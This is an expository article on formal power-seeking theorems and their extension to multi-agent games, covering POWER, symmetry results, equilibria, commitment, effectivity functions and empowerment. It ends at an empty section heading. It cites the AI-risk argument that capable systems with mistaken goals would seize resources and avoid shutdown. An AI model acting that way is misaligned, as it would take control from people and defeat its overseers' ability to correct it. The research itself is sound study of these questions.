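# Power and power-seeking theorems in settings with several agents

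## What do the power-seeking theorems say about a single agent?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what we can predict of an agent's actions when we know that it pursues its goal well but don't know what the goal is. In many environments, the best early moves for most goals are the ones that keep more options open. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, proved the best-known of these results with several co-authors between 2019 and 2022. They wanted a precise version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things, such as staying in operation and holding resources, because these help with almost any goal.

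Researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that power helps with nearly any goal, so a capable system whose designers got its goals wrong would have a reason to take power from people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces this idea to papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012).

That worry involves at least two parties, the system and the people, but the theorems model a single agent. It helps to understand the single-agent results before adding other agents that also make choices, and one small example is enough to illustrate nearly all of them.

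### One final state or three

An agent has two actions at its starting point. Left takes it to a final state L. Right takes it to a junction J, where it picks one of three final states, A, B or C. Once the agent reaches a final state, it stays there forever.

This is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. (In the example every probability is 0 or 1.) A reward function R attaches a number to each state, and that number stands for how much the agent wants to be there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy from a state s produces a sequence of states s, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the policy's value is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

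V(s,γ) = R(s) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards after the present step, and one with γ near 1 gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future. The optimal value, V∗(s,γ), is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s.

Now suppose nobody knows the reward function. A reward distribution represents this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible reward functions. The simplest choice for the example is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

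### POWER as the average best value

Turner's proposal was to treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, gave the first formal version, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended it to a much wider class of reward distributions. They write the measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

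POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s,γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward distribution. This average is taken after the agent picks the best policy for each goal separately, so POWER is high in states from which the agent could do well at many different goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. Later rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), and that sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step and lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

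At L the agent has no choices left and collects R(L) at every later step. The mean of a uniform draw is 0.5, so POWER(L,γ) = 0.5. At J the agent goes to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward and collects it at every later step, so POWER(J,γ) is the expected maximum of three uniform draws. The probability that all three fall below x is x³, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − x³ from 0 to 1, which is 0.75. Both values hold for every γ. With n final states behind the junction, POWER at J would be n/(n+1), so each extra state adds POWER, but less than the one before. A different reward distribution would give different values.

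Turner and colleagues call one action POWER-seeking relative to another when it leads to a state with more POWER (on average, if chance plays a part). Going Right is POWER-seeking relative to going Left.

### The symmetry theorem

Turner and colleagues prove a separate result about which choices tend to be optimal, because comparing POWER does not by itself predict behaviour. If the outcomes on one branch include a relabelled copy of the outcomes on another, the larger branch is optimal for most reward functions.

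"Outcomes" here means the places where the agent spends its time in the long run, and "optimal" means earning the highest average reward per step, which is the limiting case γ = 1. Left has a single outcome, staying at L. Right has three: staying at A, at B or at C. A relabelled copy exists if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every outcome on the smaller branch into an outcome on the larger one. Swapping L with A does it. (There is a side condition. The remaining outcomes in the environment that are best for some goal must share no states with the ones under comparison. In the example no others remain.)

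"Most" also has a technical meaning, which is rather weak. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions of it that come from shuffling its rewards among the states, which is why Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the set-up the Orbital Markov Model. Most reward functions favour the larger branch, in the theorem's sense, if in every orbit at least as many shuffles make only the larger branch optimal as make only the smaller branch optimal. Ties count for neither side, so the theorem guarantees that the larger branch wins in at least half of the shuffles that are not ties. If the larger branch also has an extra outcome that is uniquely best for some goal, it comes out strictly ahead in at least some orbits.

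In the Left/Right example, the share is well above half and easy to count by hand. Suppose some goal makes Left best, as in the top row here.

| Rewards | L | A | B | C | Best branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Left |
| Swap L and A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Right |
| Swap L and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Right |
| Swap L and C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Right |

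Each goal that favours Left yields three that favour Right, one for each swap of L's reward with that of A, B or C. No Right-favouring goal is produced twice, because undoing its swap gives only one original. Four distinct rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, 6 with the highest reward on L and 18 with it on A, B or C. Right is therefore optimal for three quarters of goals.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turn this kind of count into a general theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. When the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They apply the theorem to a toy environment from the 2021 paper, with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can remain. The earlier theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for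 at least half of reward functions. The newer one raises this to at least three quarters, by the same arithmetic as in the table. They suggest that in a game as large as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

Designers may be far more likely to pick some goals than others, so counting shuffles doesn't by itself give a probability. Tarsney argues that someone who is truly ignorant of an agent's goal should treat any assignment of utilities to outcomes as exactly as likely as any reshuffling of it. Under that assumption, and if ties are ruled out, the 18 arrangements in 24 become a 75% chance that Right is optimal. This holds even if the rewards are not uniform or independent.

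The three quarters belongs to a fully far-sighted agent. A less patient one also cares about the reward at J, which it collects while passing through. Per step, Left is worth R(L), while Right is worth (1−γ)R(J) plus γ times the best of R(A), R(B) and R(C). For a uniform draw, the chance that R(L) falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the chance that Right is optimal equals the expected worth of Right:

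0.5(1−γ) + 0.75γ = 0.5 + γ/4

That figure is close to 50% for a very short-sighted agent, 62.5% at γ = 0.5, and almost 75% at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues have a companion theorem that holds at every discount factor, but it requires more symmetry, with the paths on the two branches matching step for step. The paths here don't match because Right passes through a junction and Left doesn't. Adding an intermediate state before L would make them match.

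The theorem is not a tautology, even though the definition of POWER already refers to achieving goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is usually not optimal. An agent chooses between two junctions. One gives access to three final states, and the other gives more direct access to two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 3/4 at the first junction and 2/3 at the second. Yet heading for the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for the remaining goals it is a detour. POWER is an average of how well the agent could do across goals, whereas the theorem is about how many goals make an action optimal, so the two can give different answers. They agree at forks like the Left/Right one, where the branches lead to separate sets of outcomes.

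The agent doesn't have to be a perfect optimiser. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability, which means that whenever the agent's settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, some reshuffling of those settings leads it to the larger set. An agent that picks a final state at random is trivially retargetable, and so is a simple learner that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best. An agent that goes Left whatever its settings is not retargetable. An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't competent enough. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items outside that room could not have redirected it there.

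### Where the other agents went

So far the agent has been alone. An MDP can describe a world with other agents in it, but only by treating them in a particular way. Suppose a second agent chooses action b in state s with probability π₂(b | s), and suppose the next state depends on both agents' actions through probabilities P. The first agent then faces the transition function

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

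where the sum runs over everything the second agent might do. Its choices have become part of the odds. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic: other agents can only be part of the environment, so their behaviour is fixed.

Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an illustration. They keep the rules of the game, drop the usual score, and ask which moves tend to be optimal as the reward function varies. The ghosts are part of the transition function and chase by the same rule whatever the player's goal is. The theorem applies because the environment stays the same across all the player's possible goals. A human opponent who worked out the player's goal would adapt to it, so those goals could no longer be compared within a single MDP. In the Left/Right example, going Right might lose its advantage if a second agent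 could lock doors at the junction.

The ghosts have no POWER of their own, either, because the formula contains only one reward function and one value function, and both are the player's. So we can't infer whether anyone else's POWER falls from the fact that most goals lead an agent towards high-POWER states. Proving that it falls would take a model in which other agents have goals and options too.

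In the 2019 paper, Turner described his comments on how power-seeking affects other agents as speculation and left formal multi-agent settings to future work. The 2021 paper conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Turner and colleagues extrapolate this from their results, and in the same discussion they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Turner write that the single-agent definition of POWER can't account for the actions of other agents.

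### Letting the others choose

Littman addressed this by bringing Markov games into reinforcement learning. The model, also called a stochastic game, is older, and Kaiqing Zhang credits it in lecture slides to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. In a Markov game, each of n agents picks an action in every state, the joint action sets the probabilities of the next state, and each agent has its own reward function. An MDP is a Markov game with n = 1.

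A strategy is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every agent. Agent i's value now depends on the whole profile, usually written (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where πᵢ is the agent's own strategy and π₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's.

An agent's best response is a strategy that does as well as possible given what the other agents do. When π₋ᵢ is fixed, agent i faces an ordinary MDP with the averaged transition function above, and a best response is an optimal policy in that MDP. The single-agent theorems therefore apply to each fixed π₋ᵢ separately.

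A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the others', so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor have two obvious equilibria: both keep to their own left, or both keep to their own right. Other games have equilibria only when the players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to an opponent who notices and chooses paper.

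These two games are also opposite extremes in how closely the players' interests align. The walkers are in a common-payoff game, where every player always receives the same reward. Rock-paper-scissors is a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number. If that number is 0, as it is when a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, the game is zero-sum. Many situations are neither common-payoff nor constant-sum.

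Even for the walkers, whose interests are identical, the value of keeping left depends on which side the other person takes. In an MDP, the state, the goal and γ determine V∗. In a Markov game, the best value an agent can get also depends on the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, so the formula for POWER is incomplete until those policies are specified.

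## How can power be defined when it depends on what others do?

Any measure of an agent's power in a game needs an assumption about what the other agents do. Stavrianos uses a team project as an example. Each member has some aim for the finished work, and how well you achieve yours depends on your teammates. If they do everything you want, you get the best result that any combination of actions could produce. If they sabotage you, you get whatever you can achieve despite them. Real teammates mostly do neither, because they have their own aims, which partly agree with yours.

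Each assumption leads to a different definition. In the table, a is the agent's strategy, b is everyone else's strategies, and r(a,b) is the agent's expected reward. E is the average over the agent's possible goals, as before. The formulas are for a game in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In a Markov game, a value that adds up rewards over time would replace r.

| Definition | Formula | What it measures |
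|---|---|---|
| Best case | E[max_a max_b r(a,b)] | What the agent could get if the others did as it wished |
| Guaranteed value | E[max_a min_b r(a,b)] | What it can secure even if the others do their worst |
| Best response | E[max_a r(a,b)], for one given b | What it could get by adapting perfectly to what the others are doing |
| Equilibrium value | E[r(a∗,b∗)], where (a∗,b∗) is a Nash equilibrium | What it gets when everyone has adapted to everyone else |
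| Influence over another | max_a r_j(a,b) − min_a r_j(a,b) | How far its choice can move the reward of another agent, j |

For any b, the best-response value lies between the guaranteed value and the best case. The equilibrium value is the best-response value for b = b∗.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. It takes both of them to catch a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. One hunter's rewards are:

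| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 1 | 1 |

The hunter has only one goal here, so averaging over goals changes nothing. The hunter's best-case value is 3. The guaranteed value is 1, because hunting hare yields 1 whatever the other hunter does, and giving any probability to hunting stag lowers the worst case.

The best-response value depends on how likely the partner is to hunt stag. If that probability is q, hunting stag yields 3q on average and hunting hare yields 1, so the value is the larger of the two. It stays at 1 until q reaches 1/3, then rises to 3 at q = 1.

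At equilibrium the value to the hunter is 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Both outcomes are equilibria because neither hunter gains by switching alone. (There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 1/3, and it too is worth 1.) The rules and rewards are the same in all three, so the game alone doesn't determine how much the hunter gets, even when both hunters play as well as they can given what the other does.

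Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, who measured POWER in small simulated worlds with two agents, fix the human's policy before the AI system learns its own. They chose not to define POWER by the values at a Nash equilibrium, the obvious extension of the single-agent formula, because a game can have several equilibria, which leaves POWER under-determined. One could add a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as taking the one that is best for everybody, but the result would then depend on the rule as well as on the game.

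Your influence over the other hunter also depends on what that hunter is doing. If they are going for stag, your choice determines whether they get 3 or 0. If they are going for hare, they get 1 whatever you do, so you have no influence over their reward.

### From enforcing one's will to a fixed profile

Turner first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of the other players, which is close to the guaranteed value. On this view, everyone else would minimise the agent's reward for whatever goal it had. He came to think this wasn't quite right, and made little progress until he started working with Stavrianos.

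The stag hunt shows one problem with defining power as guaranteed value. A hunter whose neighbour always hunts stag and a hunter whose neighbour always hunts hare both have a guaranteed value of 1, although the first could catch a stag every time by hunting stag too.

Stavrianos and Turner instead chose the best-response definition, by analogy with the single-agent case. In a game where everyone acts once, the other players' strategy profile takes the place of the MDP's current state, so an agent's POWER is the average of the best reward it can get against that profile.

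Stavrianos states the definition for Bayesian games, in which each player has some private information, called its type. A joint probability distribution, known to everyone, assigns the types. The players then act simultaneously, and each player's reward depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. The type plays the role of the goal. For a strategy profile π, player i's POWER is

POWERᵢ(π) = E_t [ max_a E[ rᵢ(t, a, a₋ᵢ) ] ]

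Here t is the player's type, a is its own action, and a₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions. The inner average is over the others' types and the outcomes of their randomised strategies, which player i can't know when it acts. Player i's own strategy has no effect on the result, because the formula replaces it with the best action for each type. For example, a hunter who always chases stags alone has as much POWER as one who chooses well with the same neighbour. Stavrianos and Turner used this definition to prove their theorem on constant-sum games.

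The alignment researcher Adam Shimi objected that the new definition hides much of the difficulty in its extra parameter. Using a fixed profile requires finding out what the other players will actually do, which Turner's original idea did not, and inferring other agents' strategies is itself a hard problem. Shimi granted that Stavrianos and Turner deal with part of this by connecting POWER to Nash equilibria. This connection helps less in games with more than one equilibrium, such as the stag hunt.

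The objection seems to hold against any attempt to forecast an agent's POWER among strangers, but it matters less for comparisons. Without knowing the partner's reliability, q, we can still say that a hunter's POWER never falls as q rises, and that small increases make no difference while q is below 1/3.

Defining power as what an agent can guarantee remains in use because it doesn't require predicting what others will do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's power this way, with a separate value for each utility function instead of an average.

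### Do the others know the agent's goal?

"The others do their worst" can mean two things, depending on what the others know. In the earlier example, junction J has three final states and a POWER of 0.75. Suppose a hostile locksmith locks one of the three doors before the agent chooses.

A locksmith who doesn't know the agent's goal can do no better than lock a door at random. The agent then takes the better of the remaining two, and the expected maximum of two uniform draws is 2/3. A locksmith who knows the goal locks the best door, so the agent gets the second-highest of three draws. That averages 1/2, the same as the POWER of the dead end L.

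The formulas differ only in where the minimum goes:

- goal unknown: min_b E[max_a r(a,b)] = 2/3
- goal known: E[min_b max_a r(a,b)] = 1/2

The value when the opponent knows the goal is never higher than the value when the opponent doesn't, because an opponent who can pick a different b for each goal does at least as much damage as one who must pick a single b for all of them.

Hiding its goal hurts the agent when the other party is friendly. Suppose all three doors are locked and a helper can open one. If the helper knows the goal, it opens the best door and the agent gets 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 if the helper chooses a door without knowing the goal.

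Turner's original idea corresponds to the case where the other players know the agent's goal, since they minimise whatever the agent wants. The Bayesian game allows for anything between full knowledge of the goal and none. Its joint distribution can correlate the players' types, so that an opponent can infer something about the agent's type from its own and use this in its strategy.

### Who commits first?

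Turner used the game of Chicken to illustrate another kind of power that the fixed-profile definition leaves out. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −10.

With these numbers, a driver's best case is 1 and the guaranteed value is −1, which the driver can secure by swerving. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver can determine which one they play by tearing off their own steering wheel in full view of the other. The other's best response is then to swerve, so the first driver gets the best case and the other gets only the guaranteed value.

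The value of being able to commit is

max_a r(a, B(a))

where B(a) is the other player's best response to a. Economists call this the Stackelberg value. It is also the best result in the stag hunt: a hunter who visibly sets off after the stag gives the partner a reason to follow, and both get 3. So commitment in Chicken is a way of taking something from the other player, while in the stag hunt it helps both.

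A driver only has to convince the other driver that the steering wheel will come off. Turner therefore describes the advantage as one of coming first in "logical time." Some ways of making decisions may be good at getting other reasoners to treat one's choice as settled and adapt to it. He considered the problem intriguing but outside the scope of his work with Stavrianos, which was about competition over resources.

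The best-response formula holds b fixed while varying the agent's actions, so it doesn't measure the agent's ability to change b. A driver facing someone who always goes straight has a POWER of −1, even if a convincing threat would have made that person swerve.

### Forcing and preventing

In matching pennies, committing first is a disadvantage. Ann and Bob each lay down a coin. Ann wins if the coins show the same side, and Bob wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If Ann has to show her coin first, Bob picks the opposite side and wins every time. If Bob has to show his first, Ann matches it and wins.

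When both coins stay covered and neither player randomises, Ann can't force a match, because for either side of her coin there is a choice by Bob that spoils it. But Bob can't prevent a match either: for either side of his coin, there is a choice by Ann that produces one. The two conditions differ in the order of "some" and "every":

- Ann can force a match: for some strategy of Ann's, every strategy of Bob's gives a match.
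- Bob can't prevent a match: for every strategy of Bob's, some strategy of Ann's gives a match.

If Ann can force an outcome then Bob certainly can't prevent it. Matching pennies shows that the converse fails.

Logicians and political scientists worked on this question long before anyone defined POWER. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes their main tool, the effectivity function, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1982 to study voting in committees. The function lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force whatever everyone else does, and it doesn't depend on the players' rewards or goals.

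The encyclopedia's example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy could pass or block a proposal together, but no country could do either alone. Luxembourg's vote never made a difference, since the other countries' votes were all even and couldn't add up to 11. For acts that didn't come from the Commission, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg's vote could matter if it was the fourth.

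Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, uses the game of matching pennies to argue that an agent who can't force an outcome may be in one of two very different positions. The agent may still be able to prevent the outcome, as a voter who can't pass a bill may be able to block it. Or the agent may be unable to force either the outcome or its opposite, which Wang calls full inability. Ann, with her coin covered, is in this second position because she can't force a match or a mismatch, although she and Bob can force either by acting together. Wang suggests full inability as a standard for containing AI systems, because a system able to guarantee that no breach occurs could use that ability as leverage.

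In two-player games of perfect information, where the players move in turn and see every earlier move, a player can force the outcome to lie in some set exactly when the other player can't prevent it by forcing the outcome to lie outside. This property is called determinacy. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist note in *A new game equivalence, its logic and algebra* that determinacy may fail when players are uncertain about where they are in the game, as they are when coins are covered.

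The same distinction applies to rewards. Without randomising, Ann can force a reward of only 0, but Bob can't prevent her from getting 1:

max_a min_b r(a,b) = 0, while min_b max_a r(a,b) = 1

The gap closes when the players can randomise. If Ann tosses her coin, she gets 1/2 on average whatever Bob does, and Bob can hold her to 1/2 by tossing his. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with randomising, the two values are always equal in finite two-player zero-sum games, and the same is true of constant-sum games. Ann can only guarantee an average, however, and neither player controls the result of any single round.

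These distinctions affect whether one player's gain in power is another's loss. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, defines power as the capacity to bring about or rule out outcomes, alone or with others, and analyses it without considering the players' preferences. He finds that when a group gains power, either everyone outside it loses power or nobody does.

Suppose Bob sees Ann's coin before he chooses. He can now force a match or a mismatch, whereas before he could force neither. Ann could force neither before and still can't, so measured by what each player can force, Bob has gained power and Ann has lost none. Measured by what the other player can't prevent, Ann has lost a great deal, because Bob can now prevent a match and before he couldn't. And if both may randomise, Ann's guaranteed reward has fallen from 1/2 to 0, while Bob's has risen from 1/2 to 1. Whether power looks scarce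 therefore depends on the measure, even when the change in the game is the same.

### Empowerment

Another tradition measures an agent's control over its future without mentioning goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005:

𝔈(s) = max_p I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows, or as much of it as the agent can sense. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all probability distributions p that the agent could use to pick its actions. This maximum is a channel capacity, the most information that a sender could get through a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is the later state.

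If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the junction with three open doors, and 0 at the dead end L.

When a second agent is present, the first agent's empowerment depends on the second's policy, just as POWER does. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study a human and a robot in a Markov game. They average the transition probabilities over the robot's policy and compute the human's empowerment from the resulting probabilities.

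In matching pennies, Ann's empowerment depends on how Bob plays. If Bob always plays heads, Ann's choice determines whether the coins match, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Bob tosses his coin, the coins match half the time whatever she does, so she has 0 bits.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, analyse this structure as a channel that two senders share. In their version, the output is 0 if two binary inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. The channel can carry only one bit in total, and an agent that varies its input adds noise for the other. A shared signal lets the agents take turns, so that one keeps its input fixed while the other acts, and each gets half a bit on average. Without a signal, the best equal split is only about 0.21 bits each.

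Coordination can also raise the total amount of information that agents' actions can transmit to their environment. Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents in a one-dimensional corridor where each can step left, step right or stay put, but they can't share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, all nine combinations of moves have different results, and the total is about 3.17 bits whether or not they coordinate. When the agents stand side by side, collisions reduce the total to 2.5 bits if they act independently and about 2.58 if they coordinate.

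An earlier experiment found that agents can gain empowerment by getting in each other's way. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, put two agents with rigid bodies on an 8-by-8 grid and blocked any move that would make them overlap. They varied the size of the bodies and how much each agent could sense of the other's position. When the agents could collide, empowerment rose with how much they sensed of each other. It also rose with body size until the agents became too large to move freely, and then it fell. This is probably because an agent that can block another affects where the other ends up, and that effect counts towards its own empowerment if it can sense the other's position.

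Transfer empowerment measures this influence separately. It is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to what another agent later senses:

𝔈ᵀ(s) = max_p I(Aᵢ; S′ⱼ | s)

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses transfer empowerment alongside ordinary empowerment to design hostile video game characters, which try to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. Transfer empowerment resembles the last definition in the opening table, influence over another's reward, but it counts every difference an agent can make to the other, whether or not it affects the other's reward.

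*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where every agent seeks empowerment at once. It treats the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel and looks for a Nash equilibrium in the agents' distributions over actions. Under certain conditions, its algorithm converges to the same solution from any starting point, which avoids the problem of having several equilibria.

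Shah and colleagues tested the method on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were about equal, both pendulums could end up upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the agent receiving help got upright with much weaker motors than it otherwise needed.

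Empowerment leaves out goals, so nobody has to choose a reward distribution, but it can then be high because of options that are useless for every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible human goals and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the way to every goal is blocked, but at each step the human can flip one of seven switches unrelated to the goals or do nothing. These eight options per step give the human 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under another policy, the switches are frozen and the human can reach whichever goal they want. They can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never reach any, which makes 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits of empowerment (log₂ 13). A robot that maximises the human's empowerment would therefore choose the policy that blocks every goal.

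The two kinds of measure agree more closely in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal, so any influence over outcomes was relevant. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises as goals become more attainable. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

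## Which single-agent results survive when other agents respond?

The power-seeking theorems compare many goals within one environment. Other agents can be part of that environment as long as they behave the same way whatever goal the agent under study has. If their behaviour changes with that goal, the central step of the proof can fail, and keeping options open may be the worse choice for most goals.

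### When the others' behaviour doesn't depend on the goal

The agent from the earlier example can go Left to the final state L, or Right to a junction J with doors to A, B and C. Suppose a porter controls the doors. Nine times in ten he opens the door the agent asks for, and otherwise opens one of the three at random. The agent is fully far-sighted, so only its final state matters.

Three steps turn this two-player game into an MDP:

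1. Write the porter's policy as probabilities. He grants the request with probability 27/30, and he opens A, B or C regardless of the request with probability 1/30 each.
2. Average the game's transition probabilities over his choices. An agent that asks for A now reaches A with probability 28/30, and B or C with probability 1/30 each.
3. Keep the states, the agent's actions and its rewards. (If the rewards depended on what the porter did, we would average them in the same way.)

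The single-agent theorems then apply if the new MDP meets their conditions. They apply even if the porter reacts to the agent's conduct, for instance by refusing agents who were rude to him the day before, as long as the state records whatever he reacts to.

POWER now depends on the porter's policy. With independent uniform rewards, the agent gets the best of three draws nine times in ten and a random draw otherwise, so POWER at J is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725, compared with 0.75 without the porter.

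After this small change, the symmetry theorem no longer applies, because it requires the outcomes on the Right to include a relabelled copy of "stay at L for certain", and the agent can no longer be certain of getting through any particular door. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

For example, the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. If L has one of the three high rewards, Left is better, because Right carries a small risk of the 0 and is worth at most about 0.97. Right is better only if L has the 0. So Left is better in 18 of the 24 assignments, whereas without the porter Right would be better in 18.

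Goals like this one are uncommon if the rewards are uniform. As before, the chance that Right is optimal then equals its expected worth, 72.5%. The theorem would guarantee a tendency to go Right within every set of shuffles, but here the tendency survives only on average.

Treating other agents' policies as fixed is most reasonable when those agents adapt much more slowly than the agent being studied. Harris and Suo's gridworld experiments rely on this assumption, and Harris considers their set-up a useful model of the long-run limit but not of the transition towards it.

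### When the others respond to the goal

The symmetry proof pairs each goal that favours Left with one that favours Right, for instance by swapping the rewards of L and A. This assumes that door A is still available after the swap.

Replace the porter with the hostile locksmith who knows the agent's goal and locks its best door. The goals from the original table then come out differently:

| Rewards | L | A | B | C | Locked door | Best reward left on the Right | Best branch |
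|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A | 0.3 | Left |
| Swap L and A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A | 0.3 | Left |
| Swap L and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | B | 0.6 | Right |
| Swap L and C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | C | 0.6 | Right |

The locked door changes from row to row, so the goals can no longer be compared within a single MDP, as the proof requires. The agent cannot use the door it wants most in any of the four rows.

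How much this matters depends on what the second agent does. The next table shows this with a worked example, not a published theorem. It assumes independent uniform rewards, so the share of goals for which Right is better again equals the expected worth of Right.

| What the second agent does at the junction | What the agent gets by going Right | Share of goals for which Right is better |
|---|---|---|
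| Stays passive, or helps the agent to its best door | Highest of three draws | 3/4 |
| Locks one door at random | Higher of two draws | 2/3 |
| Picks the door itself, by an unrelated goal | A random draw | 1/2 |
| Locks the agent's best door | Middle of three draws | 1/2 |
| Picks the agent's worst door | Lowest of three draws | 1/4 |

When the second agent is passive, or locks a random door or the best door, the figures are the values of POWER at J from the earlier examples. Help adds nothing for an agent with a free choice, because it already takes its best door. A random draw averages 1/2. The lowest of three draws exceeds x with probability (1 − x)³, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1/4.

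The two cases with a share of 1/2 match only because there are three doors. With n doors, if the second agent locks the best one, the second-highest of n draws remains and the share becomes (n − 1)/(n + 1). For ten doors that is 82%, compared with 91% when the second agent is passive. If the second agent instead picks the door by an unrelated goal, the share stays at 50% however many doors there are. If it picks the agent's worst door, the share with ten doors drops to 9%. A rival who can only remove options must remove about half of them before Right loses its majority, while one who makes the final choice removes the larger branch's advantage immediately.

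A game with a strategic second agent can still reduce to an MDP. If the second agent picks the door to serve a goal unrelated to the first agent's, she will pick the same door whatever the first agent wants. Her best response is then a fixed rule, so the first agent faces an MDP in which Right leads to a single state.

The reduction fails if the locksmith has to act first and anticipate the agent. Suppose she must lock one door, knows the agent's goal, and wants the agent to end up in whichever state best suits her own unrelated goal. The agent will take the best door left open. She can send it to its second choice by locking its first, or to its first choice by locking any other door. She prefers each of these outcomes half the time, so Right is worth ½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8. Both players are choosing best responses, so 5/8 is the share at equilibrium.

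Larger games rarely allow such a simple calculation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a Markov game has equilibria rather than a single optimal policy. If one agent's goal changes, every agent's equilibrium strategy may change, and there may be several equilibria both before and after. Counting the goals that favour an action would therefore require first choosing an equilibrium for each goal.

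No published power-seeking theorem appears to cover equilibrium policies in Markov games. The theorems Thorstad discusses all concern one decision-maker. Stavrianos planned to extend the multi-agent definition of POWER to games with many steps, but his theorem is about games in which everyone acts once.

### Retargetability among other learners

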